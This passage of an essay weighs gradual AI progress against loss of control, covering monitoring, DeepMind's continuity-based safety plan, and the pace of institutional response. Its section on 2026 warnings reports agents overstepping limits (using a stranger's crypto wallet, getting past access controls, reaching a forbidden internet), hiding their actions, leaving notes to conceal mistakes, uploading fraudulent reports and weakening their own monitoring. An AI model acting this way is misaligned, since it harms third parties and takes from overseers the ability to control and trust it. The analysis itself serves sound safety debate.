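The two sides also disagree about limits on how fast AI can develop, such as the one Narayanan and Kapoor see in the slow development of self-driving cars. Alexander and his co-authors answer that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the delay comes from present AI's inefficient learning, which could improve. A reader who teaches motorcycling objected that learners seem to start with much of the skill, perhaps from evolution, and that an AI would have to get it from somewhere else. The objection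 to the example is reasonable, but it doesn't show where the limit is.

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to audit AI systems before using them, monitor them afterwards, and give each one only the access it needs. They think this can work without solving alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend. The AI Futures Project accepts this for AI close to human level, where it gives people time to find something better. For much stronger AI, it compares these measures to relying on a good password when a foreign intelligence service is after you. Spy agencies have good passwords too, but they also check that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. If the AI systems guarding a network also have unintended aims, they may cooperate with the one they are supposed to stop.

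This comparison only works if AI becomes that much better than people, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. They predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams with simple tools at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that can't persuade its overseers is much easier to contain. The reply is that there is no reason for the limit to be at the human level, since each generation's best forecasters have outperformed the previous generation's. Neither side has much evidence about where the limit is.

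Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the risk is zero. The AI Futures Project compares this to early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth of COVID cases and others trusted that the world rarely changes that quickly. People who waited to be certain missed the weeks when preparing would have helped most.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in AI as Normal Technology that the reply "mostly talks past us". Alexander treats recursive self-improvement as the central disagreement, but they don't, because they think the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside its design. They also say that making a product available doesn't mean people use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. One survey found that most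 doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

This is a good answer about doctors and the economy, but it does little to answer the point about AI companies and armies, which can move much faster than the average user. The paper also concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so the disagreement may matter to both sides after all.

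Narayanan and Kapoor make a more damaging concession in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption" to do harm. They mean human attackers, but the same is true of a rogue AI, which could break into the database of a hospital that has never bought any AI.

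Their position on control is also partly advice, since they describe the normal technology view as a prescription as much as a prediction. In his 2026 lecture, Narayanan said that a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be a disaster whether or not its aims were good, and that avoiding it will take hard political work. This makes premise 4 a more modest claim than it seems, because gradual progress gives people the chance to keep control, but they still have to act to keep it.

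### Learning from slightly weaker systems

Safety researchers have reason to hope for gradual progress. Suppose a monitoring program catches 95 percent of a model's attempts to break a rule. If the next model is slightly better at hiding them and the monitor catches 90 percent, researchers can see the problem growing and improve the monitor. If the next model is far more capable, the figure might fall to 10 percent before anyone knows there is a problem.

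Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on gradual progress. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI abilities improve smoothly relative to the inputs to AI development. If this holds, researchers can test a safety method on present models and fix its flaws before the next step. They only have to plan for abilities that could plausibly arrive within the next few steps. For example, they can strengthen the sealed environments in which models run before any model is able to copy itself out.

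The plan can still work after a jump in ability if the model doesn't go straight from incapable to reliable, if such jumps are rare enough to deal with one at a time, and if the jump is confined to a narrow skill. For example, a model that suddenly becomes excellent at finding software flaws may still be too poor at planning to do much with them.

Besides noting that jumps were rare in past technologies, Shah and colleagues cite studies showing that broad measures of AI ability are fairly predictable. One study predicted a larger model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Another extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks through a tenfold increase in computing power, with forecasts that were off by up to 20 points. A company could prepare precisely if its forecasts were off by one point, but 20 points could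 be the difference between a model that usually fails to get out of its sealed environment and one that often succeeds.

Most of the plan would fail if AI progress were not continuous. Good results on current models would be weak evidence about later ones, and the company would need safeguards against any ability that might appear at any time. Shah and colleagues think doing this properly would become too expensive. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to systems that could replace all human work, they think some major problem would very likely go unforeseen.

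But continuity in this sense doesn't guarantee people any particular amount of time, especially if AI takes over AI research. Shah and colleagues would respond by using AI for safety work too, so that the thinking put into safety grows along with everything else. This is sensible, but it works only if people can trust the AI doing the safety work and safety research speeds up as much as the rest of AI research. There is no automatic check for whether a model is hiding its aims, as there is for whether a proof is correct.

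### The warnings of 2026

If small failures do give warning, there were many warnings in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was training had bypassed its internal controls and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to solve a test question. In September, OpenAI published six more cases. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes one from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which many copies of the model wrote summaries for their own later use that included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. In another case, models used an internal software repository as a message board while looking for missing files.

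By mid-October the list had reached 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) gives details of the four newest:

- An agent needed to buy something for its task, found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and paid with it. In its written reasoning, it had considered whether this was allowed and decided that the money was probably abandoned or would be stolen anyway.
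- An agent looking for public information got into an organisation's internal system and changed it. It kept its access even after the changes had been undone, downloaded 147,451 rows of private data and didn't mention any of this to its evaluators.
- An agent took hospital-bed data covering 24 years from a government website. The site had refused its first request, so it kept trying until it found a way around the controls.
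- An agent that knew it wasn't allowed to use the internet reached it through outside services, and went on developing the method after it had finished its task.

None of these cases was rogue AI in the full sense, because OpenAI could still stop the agents and retrain the models. But they count against the idea that AI has only the power people give it, since nobody gave the first agent a wallet. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI chose to give most of these agents internet access and powerful tools, and could have chosen otherwise. That reply doesn't apply to the last agent, which OpenAI had told to stay offline. What an AI can do depends on whether its restrictions hold as well as on what people allow, and a more capable AI is better at finding gaps in those restrictions.

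The warnings also took months to arrive. The wallet payment happened on 26 June, but OpenAI did not find it until September and published it in mid-October, after GPT-6 Astra had replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as its main model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes a similar delay for two cases that OpenAI rated critical. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the September reports included several cases that OpenAI had discovered on 25 May, sixteen weeks before it published them.

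Some warnings reached the public only because outsiders found them. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after other people had reported them. In the spring, agents took over a dormant German wiki, and Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. The company later said the takeover was not a security incident.

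A missed warning can also make further cheating more likely, because an agent whose cheating goes unnoticed still gets its reward. In the hospital-bed case, another AI model graded the agent's answers, marking some right and some wrong, but it didn't consistently flag how the agent had got the data. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, has suggested that OpenAI's training had rewarded successful cheating in this way. On 6 October, a model assigned to check other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of the results.

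OpenAI says it responded by strengthening its security controls. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that under the company's new rules, any employee can flag a case, and a report can come out before the behaviour is fixed. In September, the company said that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

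The misbehaviour continued after several months of warnings, though. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that on 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. It isn't clear whether the problem was getting worse, because OpenAI warns that its reports don't show how often models misbehave, and a growing list may partly reflect better reporting.

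### Models the public hasn't seen

Outsiders can watch only the models that companies release, though most of this discussion assumes that people can watch AI improve. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to Axios, many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop.

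The critics predicted that companies would hesitate to deploy what they can't oversee, and these companies are hesitating. But keeping a model inside the company also hides its progress, so outsiders see a sudden jump where staff saw gradual improvement. If a company releases nothing for six months while its models improve at the rate METR measured for public ones, its next release will have about three times the time horizon of its last. After a year, it will have ten times.

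Holding models back also weakens a protection in DeepMind's plan. Shah and colleagues count on wide use to reveal abilities that a company has missed, because millions of users try things that its testers don't. A model that only a few thousand employees can use gets much less scrutiny. Those employees may also be using it for AI research, the work most likely to speed up the next model. Their organisation has almost none of the usual obstacles to adoption. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

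In their essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan say the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. That may be right, but the time horizon can now double in a few months.

### Which process is faster

Premise 4 rests on the assumption that gradual progress is slow enough for people to stay in control. That depends on how fast AI capabilities improve, how fast people adopt them and how fast institutions respond, and these speeds differ enormously.

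| What changed | How long it took |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizon doubled, at the rate reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| OpenAI discovered that its agent had used a stranger's wallet | two to three months |
| The US government went from the Hugging Face disclosure to its deadline for minimum safety standards | about six months |
| Factory owners reorganised their factories around electricity | about 40 years |

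A small calculation shows why the comparison matters. Suppose that people would lose control at some level of capability, that the first clear warnings come when AI has reached a fraction $1/m$ of that level, and that capability doubles every $T$ months. People then have

$$T \log_2 m \text{ months}$$

to respond. If the warnings come at an eighth of the dangerous level, there are three doublings left. At the old rate of seven months each, that is 21 months. At 3.6 months each, it's just under 11. A government that needs 18 months to respond succeeds in the first case and fails in the second, although both curves are perfectly smooth. One that needs six months succeeds in both.

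Nobody knows what $m$ is, and better safeguards would raise the dangerous level itself. Still, the calculation shows that we need evidence about whether warnings will come early enough, and evidence that progress is continuous shows only that they will probably come.

Slow adoption gives people more time to respond only to dangers that depend on adoption. If people would lose control by putting AI in charge of factories, banks and police forces, the 40 years that electrification took are very relevant, and the slow growth in productivity is good news. Slow adoption is much less relevant to an AI that escapes from the company that built it, since it would need only computers, an internet connection and badly defended targets.

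Institutions are harder to judge. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added circuit breakers that pause trading. Automated tools have been finding security flaws in software on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders ended up using them very effectively. In both examples, however, society survived the first failures and learned from them, and resilience helps least against a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

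Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that American government works slowly. Resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, and they wrote in 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as audits. There has been some since. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that six companies had voluntarily agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards due by 31 January 2027. Six months is quick for a government, but the time horizon roughly triples in that time at METR's rate.

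Companies can also buy time by slowing down. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the company to act. But the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

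That is about one day gained for every two or three weeks of delay. The estimate comes from a model and could be far off, but a low figure is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors haven't agreed to wait. A pause by one company gives everyone else very little extra time, though the six weeks may still be very useful if Anthropic spends them fixing something it would otherwise have built into the next model.
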